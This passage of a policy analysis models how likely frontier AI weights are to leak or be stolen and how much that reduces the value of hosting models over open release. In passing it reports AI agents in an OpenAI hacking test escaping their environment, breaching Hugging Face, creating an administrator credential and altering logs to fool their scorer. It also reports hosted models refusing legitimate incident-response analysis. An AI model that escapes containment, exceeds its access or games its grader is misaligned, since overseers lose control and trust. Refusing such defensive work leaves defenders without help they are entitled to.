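The theory is plausible, but the timing limits how much it can explain. The public could use Fable 5 for three days in June, and then from July 1. Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Less than three weeks of public access was enough time to refine a model but hardly enough to build one, though Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer. The weak hacking scores also have a simpler explanation. The leading hosted models had only recently become so good at hacking, and an open-weight model would lag most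 in whatever had improved last.

If The Decoder is right, a developer's filters lengthen T for the abilities they cover by keeping the most dangerous answers out of other companies' training data. This would also apply to biology, where Anthropic's filters were at first even broader. But the extra time may be short, since GLM-5.3's developer found some way to make it good at hacking only a month or so after K3 had failed the hardest tests.

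### What could change the lag

T depends on a few companies continuing to release the weights of their best models, and they have commercial reasons to stop. Epoch AI's data list Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as available only through an API, although both companies had built their reputations on open weights. If Moonshot and Z.ai did the same, the lag of open models could grow by many months even if Chinese developers fell no further behind the frontier.

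Safety concerns could also delay releases. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Two weeks makes little difference to T, and Fasano and colleagues still got past the model's safeguards at least 64% of the time with simple techniques. But a company that accepts a two-week delay might accept a longer one for a more dangerous model.

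Legal limits on open weights look unlikely in the near future. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The White House's voluntary reviews of models for hacking risk reportedly left out open-weight models as of August (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). An American ban also wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. Tighter enforcement of chip export controls might do more, since Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia accelerators.

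Other changes would shorten T. American companies have started publishing strong models again, as Amazon did with Ergo, and more competition among open developers should shorten the wait between releases. Better distillation would also help open developers catch up. A public leak of a rival's equally good model would end T at once, so each developer has a reason to care about its competitors' security.

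A few people think the gap has nearly closed. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. That is too short for T. Raschka found K3 95 days behind when its weights came out, and Zvi guessed six months in *On Kimi K3*, partly because he expected the model to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

### Three values for T

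A reasonable range for T is 3 to 18 months, with a central estimate of 8 months. Each value includes both the time a developer keeps the finished model to itself or a few partners and the time open models take to catch up after its public release. The high value also allows for open developers becoming more cautious.

| | Lag after release | Time before release | Extra delay by open developers | T |
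|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 months | 1 month | None | 3 months |
| Middle | 6.5 months | 1.5 months | None | 8 months |
| High | 10 months | 2 months | 6 months | 18 months |

The low value uses Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on general tests. It fits a hosted model that comes out soon after its developer finishes it and shortly before a strong open-weight release. It would also fit if attackers need only general ability, such as good programming, where open-weight models lag least.

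The middle value uses Epoch AI's lag for hacking, which is also close to its stricter figure for general ability. The time before release is an assumption, since developers rarely say when they finished a model. Eight months is slightly longer than the roughly seven months that Fable 5's class seems to have lasted. For biology, the eight-month figure is little more than a guess based on the hacking data.

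The high value uses the upper end of the range of lags on private benchmarks, and UK AISI measured equally long lags for hacking in 2025. Two months matches the head start Anthropic gave cyber defenders. The other six months assume that the leading Chinese developers start holding back their best weights and that American developers don't take their place. A developer that kept a model entirely for its own use could make T even longer, because competitors couldn't distill it without access.

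## How likely are a frontier model's weights to escape in a given year?

The escape rate, λ, is the expected number of escapes per year for one developer. A rate of 0.1 means one escape every ten years on average. Nobody can measure it directly for the leading developers, because some thefts may never be discovered. It can be roughly estimated in three ways, using the developers' own record, the experience of other organizations with valuable secrets, or the judgment of forecasters. The estimates range from about one escape every 28 years to one every two years.

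### The record of the leading developers

OpenAI has hosted its strongest models since June 2020, when it opened the API for GPT-3. Anthropic and Google have done so since March 2023. By December 2026, that comes to 6.5 years for OpenAI and 3.75 each for Anthropic and Google, or 14 developer-years in total.

There seems to be no publicly known case of a complete theft or leak of a frontier model's weights from any of the three developers. In 2024, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. But the known leaks of that period, LLaMA and Miqu, both came from copies the developers had given to outsiders. NovelAI's own copy of its weights probably did leak, and this count excludes it only because NovelAI was never a frontier developer.

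Intruders have broken into frontier AI companies and their suppliers but, as far as anyone knows, have not reached the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) notes that a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In May 2026, attackers tampered with TanStack, a widely used software library, and through it reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI said they took only a limited set of credentials from its code repositories, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #71* describes how hackers stole and auctioned data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic.

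A record of zero escapes doesn't mean that the rate is zero. Suppose escapes happen independently of each other at a constant average rate. The chance of seeing none in t years is then

P(no escapes) = e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 0.05 a year, 14 years would pass without an escape about half the time, so the record fits that rate easily. At 0.5 a year, it would happen less than once in a thousand times. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this is the rate at which λt equals 3:

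λ = 3/14 ≈ 0.21 a year

This bound is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the record. It is much too high to use as a best guess.

A best guess requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before anyone looked at the record. Statisticians call this assumption a prior. A common choice, when there is little else to go on, is the Jeffreys prior, which gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/√λ and so favors low rates. Its attraction is that the answer doesn't depend on how one writes the problem, for example in terms of the rate or of the average gap between escapes. Combining it with the record gives an average of

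(number of escapes + 0.5) / years = 0.5/14 ≈ 0.036 a year

or one escape in 28 years. The extra half escape comes from the prior. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, would add a whole escape and double the estimate to 0.071. With no escapes to count, the best guess depends heavily on the prior.

### Thefts that nobody hears about

Both calculations assume that the public would know about any escape. That is reasonable for public leaks, so 0.21 and 0.036 are fair figures for those, but it is a bad assumption for secret theft. If only a share q of thefts becomes known, 14 years of observation provide only as much evidence as 14q years in which every theft comes to light, so the bound becomes 3/(14q). If q is a quarter, the bound is 0.86 a year. A developer losing weights at that rate would suffer at least one theft in 58% of years, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

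Nobody knows q. For a theft to become known, the developer usually has to notice it and somebody has to tell the public. Each step has failed in recent cases.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert came on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

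The agents had also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a separate test, another model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential. Neither account describes a theft of weights, and other barriers might still have protected the weights from an intruder with this access. But a week is long enough to copy a terabyte out slowly. These agents altered logs mainly to fool the test's automated scorer rather than to hide from OpenAI's security staff.

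The public learned of the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system only in 2024. A developer has even less reason to announce a theft of weights, because the news would alarm customers and governments and could encourage other attackers. Participants in an expert discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) worried that many AI laboratories were vulnerable to "undetected compromise."

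The clean record is also weaker evidence than 14 developer-years would suggest, because the early years count for less. For almost three of those years, OpenAI was the only developer counted, and few governments would have thought its models worth a serious operation. Starting in January 2025 leaves about 5.75 developer-years. The table shows how this changes the estimates, with and without undetected thefts.

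| Period | Share of thefts that become known | 95% upper bound, per year | Jeffreys average, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to December 2026 | All | 0.21 | 0.036 |
| January 2025 to December 2026 | All | 0.52 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 to December 2026 | A quarter | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| January 2025 to December 2026 | A quarter | 2.1 | 0.35 |

The last row is nearly useless as evidence because it depends almost entirely on the prior, and its bound allows two thefts a year from each developer. For secret theft, the developers' record therefore rules out little more than the possibility that thefts are both frequent and easy to detect.

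### Secrets that other organizations lost

The closest parallel to a theft of weights is probably the theft of the CIA hacking tools and documents that WikiLeaks began publishing in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. In 2022, a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of taking them. An internal CIA report, which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, so the stolen files may have taken up as much space as a large model. The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, about a year after it happened. According to the report, the agency might still not know about the theft if a foreign state had taken the files and kept them to itself.

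Vault 7 could make the rate for AI developers look too high, because the system that held the tools was badly monitored even by ordinary standards. The report found that it lacked proper activity logs and that staff shared administrator passwords. A developer at or just below SL3 should protect its weights better than that. On the other hand, the CIA vets its staff far more strictly than any AI company does and can threaten them with much longer prison sentences.

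The NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017 are a misleading comparison in a different way. An agency has to install hacking tools on other people's computers and on the servers it uses for attacks, and each use creates a chance to capture them. A hosted model can answer questions without its weights leaving the host's servers, so in this respect the case overstates the risk to weights. It also understates the risk in another respect, because the NSA is one of the most capable security organizations in the world. Many of the published files dated from 2013, so somebody may have held them for about three years before the public found out.

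In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$, whose members included teenagers, broke into the chip designer Nvidia. The group said it had taken about a terabyte of data and began publishing it. Nvidia confirmed the loss of employee passwords and some proprietary information. The breach shows that attackers without state backing can take large amounts of data from a leading technology company. But the files came from a corporate network where many employees needed them, and a careful developer keeps its weights somewhere much harder to reach. Extortionists also announce their thefts, which makes theft look easier to detect than it would be if a spy agency were responsible.

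Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files about its AI chips and data centers to a personal account over roughly a year from May 2022. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, cites the case as a sign that even one of the industry's security leaders wasn't ready for state spies, and puts the total at over 500 documents. Ding pasted text into a notes program and saved it as PDFs, which Google's monitoring missed. Nobody could take a terabyte of weights that way, so judging by his success would overstate the risk of employees stealing weights. The case is still relevant because he worked at one of the three developers in the count and Google didn't catch him until December 2023.

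These cases don't yield a proper rate, because the list includes only thefts and leaves out organizations that kept their secrets. The NSA and the CIA each lost a large collection of hacking tools at least once between 2010 and 2019, which gives a very crude rate of at least two losses in 20 agency-years, or 0.1 per agency per year. Most people would expect both agencies to be better at protecting secrets than an AI company.

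The delays in discovering these thefts may be more useful than the rate at which they occurred. Three of the four took between one and three years to come to light, and the exception was extortion. If thefts of weights take as long to discover, the developers' record for the most recent years, when the weights were most valuable, provides very little evidence about secret theft. A developer also might well not discover a theft until after the model's controlled life had ended.

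### What forecasters expected

In May 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), about OPT-175B, a language model that Meta was giving to selected researchers. The median forecast from 57 forecasters was a 1% chance of a leak or hack by the end of the year, and none occurred. Two months after the deadline, LLaMA, which Meta had distributed in much the same way, was on 4chan, so the low forecast for OPT-175B had been correct but gave very little warning of the LLaMA leak.

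Forecasts from the past two years are much higher. In *Security Forecast*, an April 2025 supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected the leading American companies to stay at security level 2 (SL2) until 2026, reach SL3 that year, and lose their most advanced model to China in early 2027. The predicted date of the theft hasn't arrived, but the forecast of security levels has held up well. In June 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged the companies' security to be broadly equivalent to SL3, and the reviews that Faisal describes put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December.

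The theft is one event in a story, and Dean doesn't give it a probability. One theft from the leading company in about two years would be a rate of 0.5 a year. Dean also reports that polls at AI security workshops showed "strong consensus" on whether a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, and takes the answers as a sign that companies are far from ready for such an attack. Attendees are more worried about this than most people, but they also know more about it.

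A model can have good security and still face a fairly high yearly risk of theft. Under Dean's definition, Level 3 security has a 95% chance of stopping a criminal group or insider who spends up to two months trying to steal the weights. If one serious attempt takes place every two months, and each is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

Dean also assumed that about 1% of employees with access to a leading American developer's most sensitive research would be working for a rival state in 2026, partly based on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. With about 2,000 such employees, that is 20 people. This seems high, but spies at AI companies seem more plausible than they did in 2025. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of trying to record private conversations. According to the US Department of Justice's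 *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room about two days after it was placed there. The charge concerns conversations, not weights, and no court has ruled on it yet.

The clearest numbers come from Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of …*, a play-money betting market. It pays out if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that a cyberattack probably took the weights of a proprietary model. In May 2026 the price implied a 41% chance. Spread over four companies and the remaining seven months, this is about 0.23 disclosed thefts per company per year. An automated trader that bet against this outcome estimated an 18% chance, or about 0.09 per company per year.

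No company seems to have announced a theft of its model weights by early December, and the prediction market has less than four weeks left. If none does by the deadline, that alone would be little evidence against the market's 41% estimate. The estimate was probably too high, though, because the market had only 36 traders, and a payout required someone to steal the weights and the company to discover and announce the theft before the end of the year.

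Metaculus has two more questions on the subject, both with few forecasters. *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* covers any theft or leak of a frontier developer's weights before 2030 and had six forecasters in December 2024. *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July …* is about whether OpenAI's escaped agents took any of its weights, and in September 2026 its 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance. That is high for a single incident that OpenAI and outside researchers had already investigated at length, but with so few forecasters, two or three people could move the estimate.

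The forecasts are a poor guide to the exact rate, but they suggest that most people who have thought about weight theft since 2025 expect it considerably more often than once in 28 years per developer.

### Does better hacking AI raise the rate?

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used at least three previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. It adds that experts and benchmarks had already given reason to expect such ability. RAND's 2024 scores for lone hackers and criminal groups are therefore probably too low now, especially since open-weight models can also build exploits.

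Defenders have advantages, though. The leading developers have the strongest models first, sometimes by several months, and can use them to search their own code for vulnerabilities, which outsiders can't do without access to the code. AI can also read far more security logs than any team of people. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows all intruders equally, whatever their skill, and better hacking doesn't make it easier to bribe an employee.

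An attacker can use a new flaw the day a model finds it, but a developer has to fix it on every machine without interrupting a service that millions of people use. Rebuilding data centers takes even longer. Dean assumes that even an urgent government effort, helped by AI, would need about a year to get from level 3 to level 5. The rate of secret theft is therefore probably higher now than it was in 2024 and may keep rising for a year or two. It could fall after that if developers use that time to improve their security.

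The likelihood of theft depends as much on attackers' interest as on their skill. Constantin reports that the chief executive of Strider, a company that tracks state espionage, thinks governments now target big technology companies the way they target countries. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would sell for much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, but he sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model. If he is right, thieves will mostly try early in a model's life, when its weights are worth the most to them and the controls on it would otherwise stay in force the longest.

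### Rates for public leaks and secret theft

The rates in this table are illustrative scenarios for one leading developer that hosts its models. They draw on the evidence above but don't come from any published source. Readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Scenario | Public leaks per year | Secret thefts per year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.5 |

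For rates this low, the chance of at least one escape in a year, 1 − e^(−λ), is close to the yearly rate, λ. Even at the highest rate, 0.5, the chance is 39%.

The rates for public leaks rely mainly on the developers' record, which is decent evidence here. The middle rate of 0.02 is below the Jeffreys average of 0.036 because unlikely but very high rates pull that average up. The same calculation gives even odds that the true rate is below 0.016. A lower rate also makes sense because most people able to steal a leading model would rather use it, sell it or demand a ransom than give it away. The high rate allows for an angry employee or a careless partner, and the low rate fits a developer that never lets a copy out of its own data centers. None of the three rates includes stolen copies that a thief publishes later.

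For secret theft, the middle rate is seven or eight times higher. It is close to the Jeffreys average calculated by assuming that a quarter of thefts become known, and somewhat above the crude figure of 0.1 for the NSA and the CIA. Dean's scenario implies the high rate. The low rate would be right if SL3 measures already kept out nearly everyone, as the most optimistic of RAND's experts said, and if the developers had those measures fully in place.

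All three rates are compatible with the public record. At the middle rate, the three developers would have suffered about two thefts in 14 developer-years. If each theft had a one-in-four chance of becoming known, there would be a 59% chance that the public heard of none. At the high rate that chance would be 17%, which is low but doesn't rule out that rate. It rises to about 49% if the high rate applies only from January 2025.

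If the middle rate has applied since January 2025, there is a roughly even chance that someone has already stolen a frontier model's weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google without the public finding out. A reader who finds that hard to believe has reason to use a lower rate or to assume that a larger share of thefts become public.

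## How much does the chance of escape take off the value of hosting?

At the middle values for the escape rate and the controlled life, the chance of escape reduces the value of hosting a model by about 5%. The reduction falls to about 2% if a secret theft by a state leaves the protection against everyone else in place. It rises to about 20% if four developers hold equally capable models and a thief needs only one of them. All three figures come from the same formula under different assumptions.

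### The basic formula

Suppose hosting a model would prevent 100 units of harm, spread evenly over a controlled life of one year. Escapes happen at a constant rate of λ = 0.2 a year, and the first one ends all the protection. The chance that the weights have not escaped after t years is e^(−λt), which is 100% at the start, 95% after three months, 90% after six, 86% after nine and 82% at the end of the year.

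Hosting prevents harm at the full rate until the weights escape and prevents none afterwards. The expected rate at any moment is therefore the full rate multiplied by the chance that the weights are still private. That chance averages 90.6% over the year, so hosting prevents an expected 90.6 units of harm instead of 100, a discount of 9.4%.

For other values of λ and T, the average is the area under the curve e^(−λt) from 0 to T, divided by T:

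share kept = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

The discount is whatever is left:

D = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, D is close to λT/2. In the example this shortcut gives 10%, slightly more than the exact 9.4%.

The chance of at least one escape during that year is 18%, about twice the discount. When escapes are rare, an escape is about equally likely at any point in the controlled life, so on average it comes halfway through and removes half of the protection. At higher rates, the first escape tends to come earlier. With a rate of 0.5 and a controlled life of three years, the chance of at least one escape is 78%, and the first escape removes 62% of the protection on average, so the discount D is 48%.

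| Escape rate per year | T = 6 months | T = 1 year | T = 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 9.4% | 24.8% |
| 0.5 | 11.5% | 21.3% | 48.2% |

Doubling λ has the same effect on D as doubling T, because the formula contains only their product. A shorter controlled life lowers the percentage of hosting's value lost to escapes, but it also lowers the total value, because the controls protect people for less time.

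The middle rates for a leading developer were 0.02 public leaks and 0.15 secret thefts a year, or 0.17 escapes in all. With the middle value of T, eight months, this gives a discount of 5.5%. The discount is 0.3% with the low values of the escape rate and T, and 34% with the high values.

### When the value and the risk fall

The formula spreads the value of hosting evenly over the controlled life, which gives D = 25% when λ = 0.2 and T = 3. If all the value came at the very end, any earlier escape would destroy all of it, and D would equal the full chance of an escape, 1 − e^(−λT), which is 45%. D would be 32% if the value rose steadily from zero over the controlled life, and 17% if it fell steadily to zero.

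For most models, it is probably more realistic to assume that the value of hosting falls over time. Open-weight models gain on a hosted model throughout its life, so blocking someone from using it prevents less and less. The head start for defenders also comes at the beginning of the model's life. The value could rise for a while if attackers need months to learn what a new model can do for them, but this seems unlikely to outweigh the steady progress of open models.

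D also depends on when the risk is highest. Suppose the escape rate is 0.3 for the first six months of a one-year life and 0.1 for the rest. The chance of an escape during the year is still 18%, but D rises from 9.4% to 11.6% because an escape is now more likely to come early. If the two rates are swapped, D falls to 7.1%. Banerjee argues that thieves want unreleased models most, which is a reason to expect the higher rate to come first.

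Software flaws that spy agencies keep secret seem to follow the second pattern. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes a RAND study in which such flaws had an average "life expectancy" of 6.9 years, with less than a 1% risk of exposure in the first 90 days. A constant rate with the same average life expectancy would give a risk of about 3.5% over those 90 days, so exposure must have been rarer at first than later. Weights may not behave the same way, because nobody else can find a copy of them through independent research.

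A changing rate is easy to handle wrongly. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the same exponential formula to estimate how long a group can keep a secret, with a leak rate that rises with the number of people who know it. For a group whose members gradually die, Grimes multiplied the current rate by all the time that had passed. In one example the chance of exposure reached 38% after 29 years and then went down, which is impossible, because a secret that has come out stays out. The published *Correction* (2016) adds up the rate over time instead:

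P(at least one leak by time t) = 1 − e^(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds)

If a developer gives more staff or hosting partners access to a model's weights six months after finishing the model, the higher escape rate should apply only from then on.

Escapes may also come in clusters, for example when attackers find a new kind of flaw before anyone has fixed it. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) adds clustering to a standard method for deciding how much to spend on security. In this model, each attack's chance of success depends on the defenses at the time, which weaken unless the owner keeps investing.

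Clustering of escapes lowers D if the average rate stays the same, because a second escape soon after the first does little extra damage. Suppose a developer is equally likely to face 0.4 escapes a year for three years or none at all. The average rate is 0.2 a year, but D is 21%, compared with 25% at a constant 0.2. This difference is fairly small compared with the uncertainty about the rate itself.

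### When the catch-up date is uncertain

Nobody knows T in advance, because open developers release strong models at irregular intervals. The simplest way to model this uncertainty is to assume that catch-up happens at random, at a constant rate μ. The average controlled life is then 1/μ, so an average of eight months means μ = 1.5 per year.

Control now ends with whichever comes first, an escape or catch-up. The combined rate is λ + μ, so control lasts 1/(λ + μ) years on average, compared with 1/μ if escapes never happened. Dividing the first by the second gives the share kept, μ/(λ + μ), and so

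D = λ / (λ + μ)

With λ = 0.17 and μ = 1.5, D is 10.2%, nearly twice the 5.5% for a fixed life of eight months, even though the average life is the same. D is higher because a model that happens to keep its lead for a long time accounts for more of the total value, and thieves also have longer to steal it.

Suppose, for example, that half of all models keep their lead for 2 months and half for 14, so the average is again eight months. The discount D is 1.4% for the first group and 9.3% for the second. Because the second group provides seven-eighths of the total value, the overall discount is 8.3%.

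Open developers need some time to catch up with a new model, but the random version makes open weights as likely to match it the day after its completion as on any later day. For the middle inputs, the true figure is probably between 5.5% and 10.2%.

### What remains after an escape

Hosting may still be worth something after an escape. If a share r of its value remains, only 1 − r disappears, and the discount becomes

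(1 − r) × D

The size of r depends mainly on who holds the copy and whether they can run it. At λ = 0.2 and T = 1, the discount is 2.8% instead of 9.4% if a theft leaves 70% of the value in place.

r can also be negative, which means that after the escape, hosting is worse than if the developer had published the weights at the start. One way this could happen is that a planned release would have been safer than the leak, for instance because the developer would have filtered the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights could carry risks like those of open weights but "potentially without any of the mitigations".

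Controls can also hinder defenders while the attacker has the model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers a state that already has a good enough substitute. Restricting the model then does not change the state's abilities but may leave defenders with weaker tools, so the restriction is worthwhile only if the other misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh the lost defense.

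The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how controls on hosted models can hinder defenders. According to Commey, the company's response team asked hosted AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with GLM-5.2 running on its own machines. The incident involved no stolen weights, and a developer could reduce such refusals by approving emergency responders in advance. But a defender whose tools refuse to help is at a serious disadvantage against an attacker with an unfiltered copy of a model.

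*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this disadvantage could be serious. It models a race in which an attacker finds a software flaw and builds an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. In its results, the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' AI models, and better models for both sides don't help the defender. A secret theft shifts that gap in the attacker's favor against any defender whom the developer's controls shut out.

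If r were −0.5, the discount in the example above would rise from 9.4% to 14%. A value that low seems unlikely for biological weapons, where the controls keep out many people who couldn't steal the weights themselves. It is more plausible for hacking, especially if the thief is a state and the filters block a lot of defensive work.

### Several developers with equal models

The calculation so far assumes that no other developer has a comparable model. If four developers hold equally capable models, a leak from any of them undermines the controls of all four. If each model escapes independently at rate λ, the first escape occurs at rate 4λ. With λ at 0.04 per year and a controlled life of six months, the discount rises from 1.0% to 3.9%.

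At the middle values, the same change raises the discount from 5.5% to 19.6%. A developer whose security reduced its own rate to zero would still face three-quarters of the combined risk.

Laboratories that work on dangerous viruses have the same problem. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, counted four undetected or unreported infections among workers in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one such escape. Ten is a realistic number, since *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* puts the number of laboratories doing the relevant work on bird flu in 2017 at 14.

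Estimates for a single laboratory can differ far more than that. Klotz and Sylvester report that the US Department of Homeland Security first estimated the chance of a release from a planned facility in Kansas at about 70% over 50 years, and later at 0.11%. A National Research Council committee criticized the second estimate for overly optimistic assumptions about human error and "inappropriate treatment of dependencies", among other faults.

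Failures that occur together can raise or lower the discount. Safeguards within one company may fail together, for instance when a single administrator account can switch off several of them, which raises that company's λ. Escapes at different companies may also coincide because the companies share a supplier or use the same flawed software. For a given λ at each company, 4λ is then too high, since four simultaneous escapes do little more damage than one. If the four always happened together, the discount would fall to the figure for a single developer.

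Leading models are also rarely equally capable. For a thief who wants the best one, the second-best is only a partial substitute, so 19.6% is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. But a model can score lower than its rivals on general tests and still be good enough for a particular attack.

### Counting each kind of attacker separately

Because a secret theft leaves the controls on everyone but the thief in place, it is more accurate to split the value of hosting by attacker and give each part its own rate. Suppose that 70% of the value comes from restraining criminals, small groups and other non-state attackers, who obtain the weights at a rate of 0.04 a year. The other 30% comes from restraining states, which obtain them at 0.5 a year. With a controlled life of one year,

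D = 0.7 × 2.0% + 0.3 × 21.3% = 7.8%

States account for 6.4 of the 7.8 percentage points, although they make up less than a third of the value.

Applying the same split to the middle rates for leaks and thefts gives a discount of 2.1% over eight months, less than half of the 5.5% that results from assuming any escape destroys all of hosting's value. Non-state attackers mostly have to wait for a public leak, which has a rate of 0.02 a year, while states can use either a leak or a theft, which have a combined rate of 0.17 a year. The 2.1% figure is slightly too low because criminals sometimes steal weights themselves and some secret copies later become public. If restraining states made up 70% of the value instead of 30%, the discount would be 4.0%.

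The debate over secret software flaws involves a similar distinction. Lawfare points out that RAND measured how often the flaws became public, while critics of the intelligence agencies mostly wanted to know how often rival spies secretly found them.

The 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that publishing models that can help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than hosting them behind good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from an added chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. The essay calls the estimate quite uncertain, partly because it depends on how many people would try to make such weapons.

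This comparison is close to the definition of G. If amateurs get the model only after a public leak, the middle rate and an eight-month life give a discount of 0.66%, or about 660 expected deaths for each year of hosting. The combined escape rate would give about 5,500 for the same group, because it treats every secret theft as if it also gave amateurs the model.

### Which input matters most

The table starts from the basic formula with the middle values and changes one thing at a time.

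| Version | Discount |
|---|---|
| Middle values: 0.17 escapes a year, T of 8 months | 5.5% |
| Escape rate of 0.025 or 0.6 | 0.8% or 17.6% |
| T of 3 or 18 months | 2.1% or 11.7% |
| All the value at the end | 10.7% |
| Catch-up at random, after 8 months on average | 10.2% |
| Four equal developers, independent escapes | 19.6% |
| Split by attacker, 70% non-state | 2.1% |

The escape rate affects the answer most because its plausible range is much wider than T's. The high rate is 24 times the low one, while the longest T is only six times the shortest. The formula doesn't give the rate more weight than T. The number of developers with equal models affects the answer through the escape rate.

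Most of the uncertainty in the combined rate comes from secret theft. But once the value is split by attacker, leaks matter almost as much, because they affect the larger share of the value even though they are much rarer. The 2.1% figure ranges from 0.9% to 5.1% as the theft rate goes from low to high, and from 1.6% to 4.6% as the leak rate does.

Someone who can't choose among the rates should average the discounts they produce. With a 50% weight on the middle rate and 25% each on the low and high rates, the average discount for an eight-month life is 7.3%. This is higher than the 5.5% from the middle rate alone, because the high rate raises the average more than the low rate lowers it.

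### The break-even rate

Hosting also has a cost, because people lose the benefits of having the weights. Suppose these forgone benefits are worth a share b of the harm that secure hosting would prevent. Hosting prevents (1 − D) × G and costs b × G, so it pays only as long as

D < 1 − b

If b is 80%, hosting stops being worthwhile when D reaches 20%, which happens when λT is about 0.46. With a controlled life of eight months, that is about 0.7 escapes a year.

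| Benefits forgone, as a share of harm prevented | Break-even λT | Break-even escapes per year if T is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.16 |

At the middle rate of 0.17, the harm outweighs the benefits only if the two were almost equal to begin with. Random catch-up makes hosting somewhat easier to undermine, lowering the break-even rate from 0.70 to 0.38 when b = 80% and the average life is eight months.

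There is little evidence about b. The essay on open-weight models puts the value of the expected deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and expresses doubt that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing are that large. MIT Sloan reports an estimate by Nagle and Daniel Yue that users could save about $25 billion a year by moving from closed to open models wherever it makes sense. Dividing those savings by the value of the deaths would put b between 2.5% and 25%. This comparison is very rough, because the savings come from all open models, most of which couldn't help anyone make a weapon, and the estimate leaves out benefits such as privacy and outside research.

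The essay itself reaches the opposite conclusion once it counts outside research. It argues that open weights make the public more aware of AI's dangers and help independent researchers make AI safer, and that this probably reduces the risk of an AI takeover by enough to outweigh the deaths. In that case b would be above 100%, and hosting wouldn't be worthwhile even if the weights never escaped. The essay still doesn't recommend publication, because the deaths would be a grave harm and the benefit is uncertain.

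The break-even calculation also assumes that the developer keeps hosting the model whatever happens. But after a public leak that leaves nothing to protect, it could publish the weights officially so that law-abiding users get the benefits too. Meta did something similar when it followed the LLaMA leak with a model that almost anyone could use. A developer that can do this loses nothing by hosting first, as long as b is below 100%. The break-even rate therefore matters mainly when the developer doesn't know about a theft or keeps the model closed after a leak.

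### Published models of the same choice

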